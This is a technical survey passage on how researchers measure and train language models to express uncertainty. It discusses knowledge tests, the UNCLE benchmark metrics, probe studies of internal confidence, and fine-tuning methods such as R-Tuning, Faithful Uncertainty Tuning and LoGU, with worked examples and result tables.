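Suppose the model always says that Leibniz died in 1726, when he died in 1716. Both tests with an answer key class the date as unknown to the model, so they reward a hedge on it. A test based on agreement among samples marks the same hedge as unfaithful. The answer key gives readers a more useful result, but it is a difficult training target because the model has to doubt an answer that it gives every time.

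Lucky guesses mainly affect the five-sample test. If a model has a chance p of guessing right on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For example, PaLM 2-S suggested film director, actor, musician and journalist as Scott McGrew's occupation. If one guess in five is "journalist", the model has a 67% chance of passing the test. If one in ten is, it still has a 41% chance. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question passes 97% of the time. Dates are much harder to guess correctly than occupations or the language of a film, so the test is stricter for dates. Measuring agreement among samples works better here, because the four occupations contradict one another.

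None of the three tests handles differences in prompt wording well. Asked about Toledo District, PaLM 2-S answered Belmopan after some sets of examples and Punta Gorda after others. Repeating one prompt five times would not reveal this variation if that prompt reliably produced Belmopan. The ten prompts used by Gekhman and colleagues do reveal it, but they require 170 answers per question.

There is a further difficulty, which is that a model may hold information that it never puts into an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge by ranking. They took a set of possible answers to a question, paired each right answer with each wrong one, and calculated

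knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

Two correct phrasings and ten wrong answers make 20 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and a model that ranks the correct one higher in 15 of them scores 0.75. The ranking can be based on token probabilities, which are visible in the model's output, or on a classifier that the researchers train on the model's internal activity.

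They tried both on about 1,700 questions with three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They asked only about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, to make guessing hard. The internal classifier found more knowledge than any output-based score, by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

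Under the ranking definition, the model knows those answers perfectly, which seems the wrong conclusion for judging hedges. A reader gains nothing from an answer that the model fails to give in 1,000 attempts, and any date it gives instead will be false. A hedge should reflect what the model can state, so tests based on its answers are more relevant here, despite their faults. The full definition also averages over every paraphrase of a question, but the experiment used a single wording to limit computation, so it does not resolve the problem of Toledo District.

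### Sorting claims into six groups

UNCLE is meant to compare different models' hedging on equal terms, which is difficult with open-ended requests because models may hedge about different things. When asked to introduce *The Godfather*, one model may express uncertainty about whether the characters are based on real people, and another about whether the director's vision survived the studio's interference. Neither doubt is clearly wrong, and most readers would not want to check either point.

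Yang and colleagues therefore listed the facts that each answer had to cover. For the film, these were the director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. The benchmark has about 4,000 such requests on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and they took the facts from Wikidata, an open database. Each listed fact also has its own short question, so researchers can compare a model's paragraph with its one-line answers. There are more than 20,000 of these questions. In both formats, the prompt tells the model to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of.

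GPT-4o then sorts the model's treatment of each fact into correct, incorrect or uncertain. Combined with the five-sample test, this gives six groups. Here is an invented answer with 20 claims, 12 of them known to the model and eight unknown:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Unknown | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

An ideal model would have all its claims in two cells, known and correct or unknown and uncertain. The five measures are:

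- Factual accuracy (FA) is the share of plainly stated claims that are right: 10 ÷ (10 + 6) = 62.5%.
- Uncertain accuracy (UA) is the share of hedged claims that the model does not know: 2 ÷ 4 = 50%.
- The known-to-correct rate (KCR) is the share of known facts that the model states correctly: 9 ÷ 12 = 75%.
- The unknown-to-uncertain rate (UUR) is the share of unknown facts that the model hedges: 2 ÷ 8 = 25%.
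- Expression accuracy (EA) is the share of all claims in the two ideal cells: (9 + 2) ÷ 20 = 55%.

UUR measures suppression, since it falls when the model states guesses as facts. UA measures misalignment, since it falls when the model expresses doubt about facts it knows. LoGU also uses FA and UA, but bases UA on the single short question and excludes vague doubts.

Each measure is easy to misread on its own, as two extreme models show. One hedges all 20 claims, and the other hedges none. On the four claims that the original model hedged, the second model gets the two known ones right and the two unknown ones wrong.

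| Measure | Example model | Hedges everything | Never hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA | 62.5% | undefined | 60% |
| UA | 50% | 40% | undefined |
| KCR | 75% | 0% | 92% |
| UUR | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| EA | 55% | 40% | 55% |

Hedging everything gives a perfect UUR and never hedging gives the best KCR, so the two rates need to be read together. EA is meant to balance them, but it gives the example model the same score as a model that never hedges, because the example model gained two points from its well-placed hedges and lost two from its misplaced ones. EA also depends on how much the model knows. If it knew only eight of the 20 facts, it would score 60% by hedging everything and at most 40% by never hedging.

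A model that hedges at random will have a UA roughly equal to the share of facts it doesn't know, which is about 40% in this example. A UA of 50% is therefore only slightly better than chance here. For a model that lacks only a tenth of the facts, chance would be about 10%, so a UA of 50% would be impressive.

A less obvious problem is that UNCLE's five-sample test checks knowledge at temperature 1, while the answers it scores are generated at temperature 0. A WeaklyKnown fact can pass the test with one correct sample even though the model's most probable answer is wrong. If the model hedges on that fact, as a reader would want, the scoring counts the hedge as doubt about a known fact. The researchers acknowledge that more samples or a stricter threshold might improve the test.

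### Ten models prompted to hedge

Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark on ten models released in 2023 and 2024, before any of the training described later in the paper. The table gives their results for paragraph-length answers, in per cent. The paper's table omits the share of unknown facts, but it can be calculated from the other figures because EA is the average of KCR and UUR, weighted by the number of known and unknown facts.

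| Model | FA | UA | Unknown facts (calculated) | KCR | UUR | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73.7 | 32.3 | 25 | 87.9 | 2.08 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 15 | 87.2 | 6.00 | 74.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 8.25 | 25 | 96.1 | 0.97 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 73.7 | 29.2 | 26 | 94.5 | 0.83 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.0 | 41.2 | 38 | 81.6 | 1.12 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70.2 | 40.0 | 23 | 85.4 | 0.79 | 65.8 |
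| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 46.7 | 42 | 78.9 | 2.16 | 46.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 66.3 | 37.2 | 27 | 83.4 | 1.87 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 48.7 | 57.8 | 51 | 79.9 | 4.00 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 63.2 | 44.3 | 32 | 84.7 | 2.78 | 58.8 |

Every UUR is below 10%. Even GPT-4, the best model, hedged only 6% of the facts it did not know, despite an explicit instruction to do so. Rates were also low on short questions, between 0.54% and 5.41%. Suppression was therefore by far the larger failure in these models. Because they hedged so rarely, EA mostly reflects how much a model knows.

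The paper's introduction and its discussion of results contradict each other on whether open or closed models hedge more accurately. Open models scored higher, with a UA of 37.2% to 57.8%, against 8.25% to 32.3% for the four that the paper groups as closed (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-Chat). On short questions, the closed models scored even lower, at 2.6% to 7.5%.

Much of this advantage disappears when UA is compared with the share of unknown facts. Qwen2-7B has the highest UA, but it lacks about half the facts, so random hedging would have scored 51%. Llama-3-8B beats chance by about three points. The larger open models do better, and Llama-3-70B beats chance by about 17 points, although it hedged less than 1% of the facts. GPT-4 is roughly at chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a UA of 8.25%, is well below chance, which would mean that it hedged on known facts more often than on unknown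 ones. That result needs some caution, because the paper's short-question figures imply that Claude lacked about 13% of the facts rather than 25%, though its UA is below both figures.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the figures show that asking for hedges was not enough for any of the ten, including the strongest.

### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

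A model could express misplaced doubt because it has no internal signal of which claims are weak, or because its wording does not reflect a signal it does have. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation, based on experiments with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of seven and eight billion parameters.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict some property from the activations. The probe defines a direction in that space along which the property increases.

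Miao and Ungar fitted two probes. The first predicted how often a model would solve a given problem, using the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They measured this success rate by running each problem 50 times with a prompt that didn't mention confidence. The second probe predicted the confidence rating, from 0 to 100, that the model gave when asked to rate its confidence without solving the problem.

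On test questions, using the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success rates, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in ratings. But the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

This result alone is limited evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Comparing only one direction for each property could also miss a connection that involves other directions. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each property and compared the two sets. The average angle was between 76° and 80°, about the same as for random sets. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe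 kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. This is better evidence that the model makes little use of the information that predicts its accuracy when it rates its confidence.

The alignment also depended on the prompt. Using a different method, which compared average activations for high and low values of each property, Miao and Ungar found a weak positive alignment of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the alignment fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates confidence. This explanation fits the set-up poorly, because the joint prompt asked for the rating first and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Something about the combined request changed the activations,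 but the experiment does not show that reasoning was responsible.

They also tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, average stated confidence on mathematics problems rose from 45% to 86% when they added the direction to the activations, and fell to 18% when they subtracted it. They then used the accuracy probe to choose how much to add or subtract for each question. Expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

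Miao and Ungar conclude that the problem is "readout" rather than a lack of knowledge. The evidence supports a weaker version of that claim for models of this size on questions with checkable answers. The probe shows that the activations contain information about accuracy, but it learned from thousands of graded answers that the model never saw, so it doesn't show that the model could use that information unaided. The probe also leaves 45% of the variation unexplained. Still, the result is encouraging for fine-tuning, which might only have to connect the model's wording to a signal that already exists.

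### Whether hedging words carry a steady meaning

A model could also fail at the last step, the choice of words. It might use "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent sense, which a reader could learn. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) checked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

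They collected every sentence in which a model used a particular expression, such as "I think", and estimated its internal confidence in each sentence from how much the model's sampled responses agreed. They defined the expression's meaning, for that model on that dataset, as the average of these confidences. They treated the absence of a hedge as another expression.

An expression's meaning was fairly stable within one dataset. Its average confidence on the training questions differed from the model's confidence on test questions by 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between datasets, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 within a dataset to 0.26 between datasets. In several models, an expression's average confidence rose and fell with accuracy on the dataset. "I think" therefore signalled more confidence in an easy quiz than in a hard one, and a reader who had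 learned its meaning from one would misjudge it in the other.

The order of the models' expressions was similar across datasets, but mostly because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. The average rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, it dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the five models whose results they highlight, only the small Qwen3-1.7B kept its order without them.

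This gives some support to UNCLE's decision to score each claim as hedged or not hedged, because the difference between "probably" and "possibly" seems to carry little reliable information in current models. But Liu and Cohan's prompt limited the models to one hedge per sentence, which may have narrowed the range of hedges they would normally use.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how models put uncertainty into words when the task required no self-knowledge. It gave nine models a list of 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood, and asked them to choose two descriptions from fixed lists. One described how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The other described how certain the prediction was, which depends on how closely the estimates agree. A score of 1 meant that the words rose in step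 with the numbers.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and chose the same words every time. Most of the other models, mainly small open ones, did much worse. On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. All nine used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. Giving the models exact summary figures instead of the raw list did not improve their scores, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

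The certainty score depends on how certainty is measured, though. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Certainty about a probability is also more complicated than the ordinary doubt in "I'm not sure when he died". The likelihood task is closer to ordinary doubt, and GPT-5.4's near-perfect score on it suggests that a strong model can put a known probability into suitable words. Its hedges could still be misplaced if the probability were wrong or if the model did not use it.

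## Supervised fine-tuning on answers that contain doubt

The simplest way to make a model hedge is to fine-tune it on answers that already contain hedges. Most methods of this kind follow the same recipe:

1. Let the model answer a large set of questions.
2. Estimate how much confidence each answer deserves.
3. Attach a hedge or a number that matches the estimate.
4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting text.

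Nobody has to write the examples by hand, and the last step is ordinary SFT. The confidence label estimated in step 2 matters most, because it determines what the model learns to report. Training pushes the model towards factual calibration if the labels are based on how often it is right, and towards faithful calibration if they are based on how consistently it answers.

### Labels from measured accuracy

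Lin and colleagues gave the first demonstration, using the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They wrote CalibratedMath, a test suite of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, and divided each kind into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. The training set had about 10,000 examples, mainly addition and subtraction. To make it, they sampled 100 questions from each sub-task, recorded GPT-3's answers, and labelled each answer with the share of answers in its sub-task that were right. They kept GPT-3's original answers fixed, so they were training and testing only its confidence.

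This kind of label describes a group of questions and can be wrong for any one of them. GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the label was 19%. It also correctly answered that 51 is 7 less than 58, but the label was 44%. The researchers acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication. *SaySelf* (2024), which introduces a later training method, criticises earlier methods for "inaccurate group-level confidence estimates".

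Group labels also limit how long training can usefully continue. Suppose a sub-task has two questions and GPT-3 gets one right, so both answers carry the label 50%. A model that knew which answer was right would state 100% for that one and 0% for the other, which gives a perfect Brier score, but SFT would penalise it for not giving both answers 50%. Lin and colleagues stopped after about 2,700 examples, when the Brier score on individual training questions had stopped improving even though the model was still getting closer to the labels. The trained model was moderately calibrated on new kinds of problem and much better calibrated on the kinds it had trained on.

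In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model every training question once and checked its answers against the answer key. They then built each training example from the key's answer, a fixed question asking whether the model was sure, and the reply "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. An example ending in "I am unsure" therefore contains a correct answer that the model did not give. This method uses the whole answer key, but it also trains the model on facts it may not know, which some researchers believe encourages hallucination.

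They tested models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU and on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. Their main score was average precision (AP). To calculate it, they ranked the answers from most to least confident, found the share of right answers above each cut-off, and averaged these shares. AP rises when right answers rank higher, but also when the model gets more answers right.

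On new questions from the training subjects, R-Tuning had a higher AP than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, but by less than one percentage point in five of them. In the sixth, the largest model on MMLU, AP was 68.9% with R-Tuning and 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The confidence used to compute AP combined the probability of the answer with the probability of the word "sure". A reader sees only "sure" or "unsure", so AP is a weak measure of how useful the visible wording is.

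In another version, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answer to each missed question with a stock phrase such as "It is not known." On ParaRel, the 7-billion-parameter model then answered 44% of questions and got 86% of those right. It therefore answered 38% of all questions correctly, about the same as before training. On MMLU it answered only 10% of questions and got 46% of those right, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 27% to about 4%. Later work often uses this refusal version. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-Tuning, citing its "broad adoption", to train models to reply "I don't know" to questions they can't answer.

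Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, used finer labels than "sure" and "unsure". They worked with two sizes of Gemini 1.0, a Google model. For each question they sampled four answers, showed each answer back to the model and asked whether it was true or false. The raw score was

probability of "true" ÷ (probability of "true" + probability of "false")

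They then corrected the raw scores with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases from score to accuracy, as measured against an answer key. If answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, every answer with that score gets a label of 0.7. The correction can't reverse the model's ranking of any two answers, so it improves calibration but does little for discrimination. The researchers left TruthfulQA out of training because the raw scores on it were so poorly calibrated.

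Chaudhry and colleagues converted each corrected score into a phrase, using a survey in which people assigned probabilities to common expressions. "Almost certain" covered 0.87 to 0.99, "probably" 0.63 to 0.74 and "unlikely" 0.18 to 0.39. They added the phrase before the answer, after it, or inside it, as in "There is a very good chance that it is sulphur." They judged the resulting models well calibrated, at both sizes, on new questions from the two datasets used for training. Removing wrong answers from the training data made no significant difference, which suggests that SFT can safely include a wrong answer if it is suitably hedged.

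Uncertainty phrases placed after the answer gave the lowest calibration error. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest this is because a hedge at the end can't influence which answer the model gives, while starting with "There is little chance that" may lead it to choose a different one. The best placement is still an open question, and Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* whether a model should signal doubt while it is still reasoning or later in its response.

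### Labels from the model's own consistency

Labels can also come from disagreement among the model's own answers. For a variant called R-Tuning-U, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured their entropy, which is zero when all ten agree and grows as the answers differ more. They labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure" and the rest "I am sure". The table compares the two sources of labels by AP, in per cent, on new questions from the training subjects.

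| Test | Model size | Accuracy labels | Consistency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 3B | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| ParaRel | 7B | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| ParaRel | 13B | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| MMLU | 3B | 25.0 | 24.6 |
| MMLU | 7B | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| MMLU | 13B | 68.9 | 66.0 |

Consistency labels worked about as well as accuracy labels, and they identify doubtful questions without an answer key. However, the fixed half-and-half split is crude, because "I am unsure" would appear in half of the training examples even for a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly.

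Training on these labels also worked better than sampling at test time. On ParaRel, ranking answers by agreement among ten samples from an ordinarily fine-tuned model gave an AP of 88% to 89%, compared with 93% to 95% for R-Tuning-U. R-Tuning-U also needs much less compute at test time, because the model doesn't have to answer each question ten times.

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces UNIT, which applies the idea to ordinary instruction data, where responses are longer. UNIT splits each response into atomic claims and, at each token of a claim, looks at the other tokens to which the model gave high probability. A second model classifies each alternative as agreeing with the original text, contradicting it or doing neither, which separates doubt about a fact from doubt about wording. UNIT then trains the model to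 state its uncertainty after the response. Because the responses come from the dataset, the label measures how well the model's predictions fit text it did not write.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also uses consistency labels, which it derives from the spread of the model's samples, but it trains the model with RL instead of supervised fine-tuning.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

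In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduce Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), a method meant to change how a model words its answers without changing which answers it gives. It needs only a set of questions, the model itself and some helper models. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult set of questions about people, films and similar subjects. To reflect the model's full range of answers, they sampled from all tokens rather than only the more probable ones.

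The confidence in each answer is the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. Suppose the model gives three different years for the Leibniz wheel:

| Answer | Times sampled | Other answers that agree | Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1673 | 6 | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | likely |
| 1671 | 3 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | unlikely |
| 1694 | 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 | impossible |

All ten answers go into the training data, each with its own hedge. The year 1673 appears in 60% of the examples, 1671 in 30% and 1694 in 10%, so a model that fits the data perfectly will give each year as often as it did before training. If the researchers had kept only the most common answer, SFT would have taught the model to say 1673 every time, and "likely" would no longer have matched how often it gave that year.

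Eikema and colleagues tried two ways of adding the hedge. In FUT-postfix, a template puts a sentence such as "It is quite likely." after the answer. In FUT-interweave, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrites the answer to include the hedge. They fine-tuned three open instruction-tuned models, Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B. On a single high-end GPU, creating the data took 15 hours and training one model took about two and a half hours.

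The table gives faithfulness on new PopQA questions, measured by cMFG, on which a model that never hedges or hedges at random scores 0.5.

| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, prompt asks for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT-postfix | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT-interweave | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Interweaving worked best for all three models, and on Tülu the template was no better than a prompt. Eikema and colleagues suggest that a model learns natural phrasing more easily. Chaudhry and colleagues got the opposite result for placement, but the two experiments used different models and measured different kinds of calibration, so neither settles the question.

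FUT mostly left the model's answers unchanged, as intended. For OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on PopQA fell from 23.6% to 23.1% with postfixed hedges and to 21.9% with interwoven ones. The researchers also sampled 20 answers per question from the model before and after training, grouped them by meaning and compared how often each meaning appeared. The shift was small, and with postfixed hedges it was smaller than the shift from requesting hedges in the prompt.

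Some of the new hedges were misplaced. With interwoven hedges, 94 of the 932 test answers were less faithful than the untrained model's, and the largest drops came where the model's answers were highly consistent. The untrained model's answers are nearly all unhedged, which is faithful when the model gives the same answer every time, so adding a hedge to such an answer can only make it less faithful.

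The wording of these answers can also mislead readers. More than half of the interwoven answers on PopQA contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sampled answer was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This scores as faithful because few other samples named Michell, but an ordinary reader would take it to deny that he directed the film, when the model was making a weak guess that he did. "I'm guessing, but perhaps Roger Michell" would convey that guess better.

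### One false belief under six labels

The two sources of labels come apart on a consistent false belief. Take again the model that says in every sample that Leibniz died in 1726, when the answer key gives 1716. Suppose that it gets 45% of similar questions right, and that its raw score for this answer is 0.9, which the correction lowers to 0.7. The methods would then produce roughly these training examples:

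| Method | Basis of the label | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy on similar questions | 1726. Confidence: 45% |
| R-Tuning | One answer marked against the key | 1716. I am unsure. |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Self-rating corrected for accuracy | 1726, probably. |
| R-Tuning-U | Spread of ten answers | 1716. I am sure. |
| UNIT | Model's expectations about a dataset's text | 1716, with a note that the date is uncertain |
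| FUT | Agreement among ten answers | It is certain that Leibniz died in 1726. |

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that FUT does not stop a model from being confidently wrong, and they leave accuracy to other stages of training. To learn the accuracy-based labels, a model needs a signal other than its own consistency, such as how obscure the subject is or the internal information about accuracy that Miao and Ungar found with their probe.

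R-Tuning-U assigns "I am sure" because the model repeatedly answers 1726, but the training text attaches the phrase to 1716, an answer the model never gave. UNIT also uses a signal from inside the model, but its result here is closer to that of the accuracy-based methods. The dataset's text gives 1716 while the model predicts 1726, and UNIT counts this mismatch as doubt.

Consistent false beliefs were probably uncommon in the FUT experiments, since only 2% to 8% of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers contained "certain". PopQA is hard for a model of that size. A stronger model would tend to repeat its answers more often, including some wrong ones, so the choice of label would matter more.

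### Stock phrases

Most of these methods draw their hedges from a short list. R-Tuning has two phrases and FUT has nine, and FUT-postfix adds one of its nine after every answer. Text with the same sentence after each claim is tiresome to read, and people may stop noticing it. The lists also disagree about what the words mean:

| Confidence | Chaudhry and colleagues | FUT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | little chance | impossible |
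| 0.25 | unlikely | unlikely |
| 0.50 | chances are about even | possible |
| 0.65 | probably | likely |
| 0.78 | likely | quite likely |
| 0.95 | almost certain | certain |

"Likely" covers 0.75 to 0.86 in one list and 0.55 to 0.70 in the other, so a reader who learned the word's meaning from one model would misread the other.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, object that such lists are too narrow to represent natural hedging, especially a set of 18 phrases that several studies use to check how a judge model scores hedges. To widen the range, they had four commercial models write hedged answers at five levels of confidence and paid people to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. A small model trained on the ratings predicted people's scores with a typical error of about 7 points, against about 17 for GPT-5 acting as judge. The comparison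 somewhat favours the small model, because the researchers discarded about three-quarters of the ratings, mainly those far from the average for their level. They also fine-tuned a Qwen model with eight billion parameters on their data and report better calibration and discrimination.

The repetition seems to come from the templates rather than from SFT. When Eikema and colleagues replaced their nine hedges with nine others, or alternated between the two lists at random, faithfulness rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80. Developers could therefore vary the wording with little loss of faithfulness. A longer list wouldn't make the hedges precise, though, because Liu and Cohan's finding that a phrase changes meaning between datasets would still apply.

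### Whether a model learns when to hedge

The main objection to SFT is that a model may learn to imitate the wording of doubt without learning when to use it. It could end answers with "I am unsure" about as often as the phrase appears in the training data, but on the wrong questions.

The loss does give the model a reason to learn the timing. Suppose 40% of the training examples end in "unsure". A model that ignores the question and always gives that word a probability of 0.4 has an average loss on it of

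−0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.67

If the model can instead pick the right word 80% of the time, and gives its choice a probability of 0.8, the loss falls to

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

This loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. But the hedge is only a few tokens of each example, and the model can lower its loss on those tokens by learning which subjects tend to be hard, without assessing its own answer. Even when the model's probabilities are good, the text it writes may not reflect them. For example, a model that gives "unsure" a probability of 0.4 on every question, and always writes its most probable word, will say "I am sure" every time.

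The refusal version of R-Tuning shows the same effect in the opposite direction. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model got about 73% of the MMLU questions wrong, so most of its training examples were refusals, and after training it refused 90% of new questions. It had mainly learned to refuse, but it had also learned something about which questions to refuse, since the untrained model was right on 41% of the questions that the trained model still answered, compared with 27% overall.

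Lin and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether GPT-3 was just copying its training answers. The model seemed to state a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in training, which looks like copying. But it learned equally well when the researchers replaced "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest" with the names John, Sam, Matt, Dan and Tom. The names had no prior link to confidence, so the model must have learned their meaning from the examples rather than from how people use confidence words.

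Lin and colleagues also checked whether the model was relying on simple cues. A statistical formula that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format predicted errors less well than GPT-3 on new kinds of arithmetic, though the difference was slight on one of the two test sets. Putting 50 examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on thousands. They take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had a signal of its own uncertainty and only needed to learn how to express it.

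FUT provides the best evidence that SFT can teach a model when to hedge. The faithfulness of OLMo 2 7B rose to 0.79, whereas hedges placed at random would have left it at about 0.5. The hedges also seem to depend on the answer and not just the question. When asked who directed *Anything Else*, the trained 13-billion-parameter model mostly called Woody Allen "very likely" or "certain", but when it sampled a different name, it called that name "almost impossible". The evidence is limited to short answers from fairly small models. The hedges also track how consistently a model gives an answer, so these results don't show whether models could learn to doubt the errors they make consistently.

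SFT also never compares a misplaced hedge with a better one, and better labels can't fix this. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues start with this kind of SFT and then add preference training, which makes that comparison.

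## The LoGU method: supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation

Yang and colleagues named uncertainty suppression and uncertainty misalignment in their paper on LoGU (long-form generation with uncertainty), which they presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna in July 2025. Their method uses SFT on answers that contain hedges to address suppression, then DPO on pairs of better and worse answers to address misalignment.

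### Why long answers are harder

Most methods that rely on SFT alone use short answers, which contain one claim and need one label. A biography may contain 40 claims, some right and some wrong. Even with only 20 claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A single label for the whole answer would therefore usually be "unsure".

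The model also has to place each hedge in the sentence that needs it while it is still writing. A method that estimates confidence afterwards can compare many finished samples, but Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid generating them, so their trained model writes its hedges in a single pass.

Long answers also let the model choose which facts to include. A model asked "When did Leibniz die?" must give a date, hedge or refuse. If asked for a biography of Leibniz, it can leave the date out, and the reader may not notice. An answer can therefore become more accurate without expressing more doubt.

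### From an answer to training data

The training data start from the model's own answers to requests such as "Tell me a bio of Suthida", the queen of Thailand. GPT-4o then processes each answer in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. It compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia or a Google search, and marks the claim as supported or refuted.
3. It rewrites some of the claims as hedges, using ten patterns that the researchers wrote by hand.
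4. It joins the claims into a readable text, with instructions to include all of them, remove duplicates and add nothing.

The prompt for the third step tells GPT-4o to leave out the doubtful detail. For example, "Kang Ji-hwan was born on March 16, 1982" becomes "I do not know when Kang Ji-hwan was born". If there is no such detail to remove, the rewritten sentence keeps the claim and hedges it, as in "It is unclear whether Chief Jones is a respected figure."

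GPT-4o revises answers in two ways. The positive revision hedges refuted claims and leaves supported claims unchanged, which is the behaviour the model should learn. The negative revision hedges supported claims and leaves refuted ones as plain statements, to give DPO an example of misplaced doubt.

A text with a hedge in every sentence is hard to read, so Yang and colleagues set a target share of hedges, a. In the positive revision, the number of refuted claims that become hedges is

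min(a/(1 − a) × supported claims, refuted claims)

The method removes the remaining refuted claims from the answer. Suppose an answer has eight supported and four refuted claims, and a is 0.2, the value that Yang and colleagues used for training. The first term is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so two refuted claims become hedges and the other two are removed. The revised answer has ten claims, of which two, or 20%, are hedges.

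The negative revision swaps supported and refuted claims in the formula. Here 0.25 × 4 = 1, so one true claim becomes a hedge. By the paper's definition, the revised answer contains only that hedge and the four false claims, leaving out the other seven true claims.

The method chooses at random which claims to hedge, so a revised biography might drop a wrong death date without comment and keep a hedge about a minor prize. Because different random choices give different texts, Yang and colleagues kept up to five versions of each answer.

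The paper's examples show that the process can go wrong. The revised biography of Queen Suthida states that she received the title of Queen Consort and later adds "I do not know what her specific royal title is". The preferred answer about Leibniz credits him with developing calculus independently of Newton, then doubts whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus". It also teaches the model to doubt something true by describing it as unclear whether he contributed to physics and diplomacy, although he worked as a diplomat for years and wrote influential work on dynamics.

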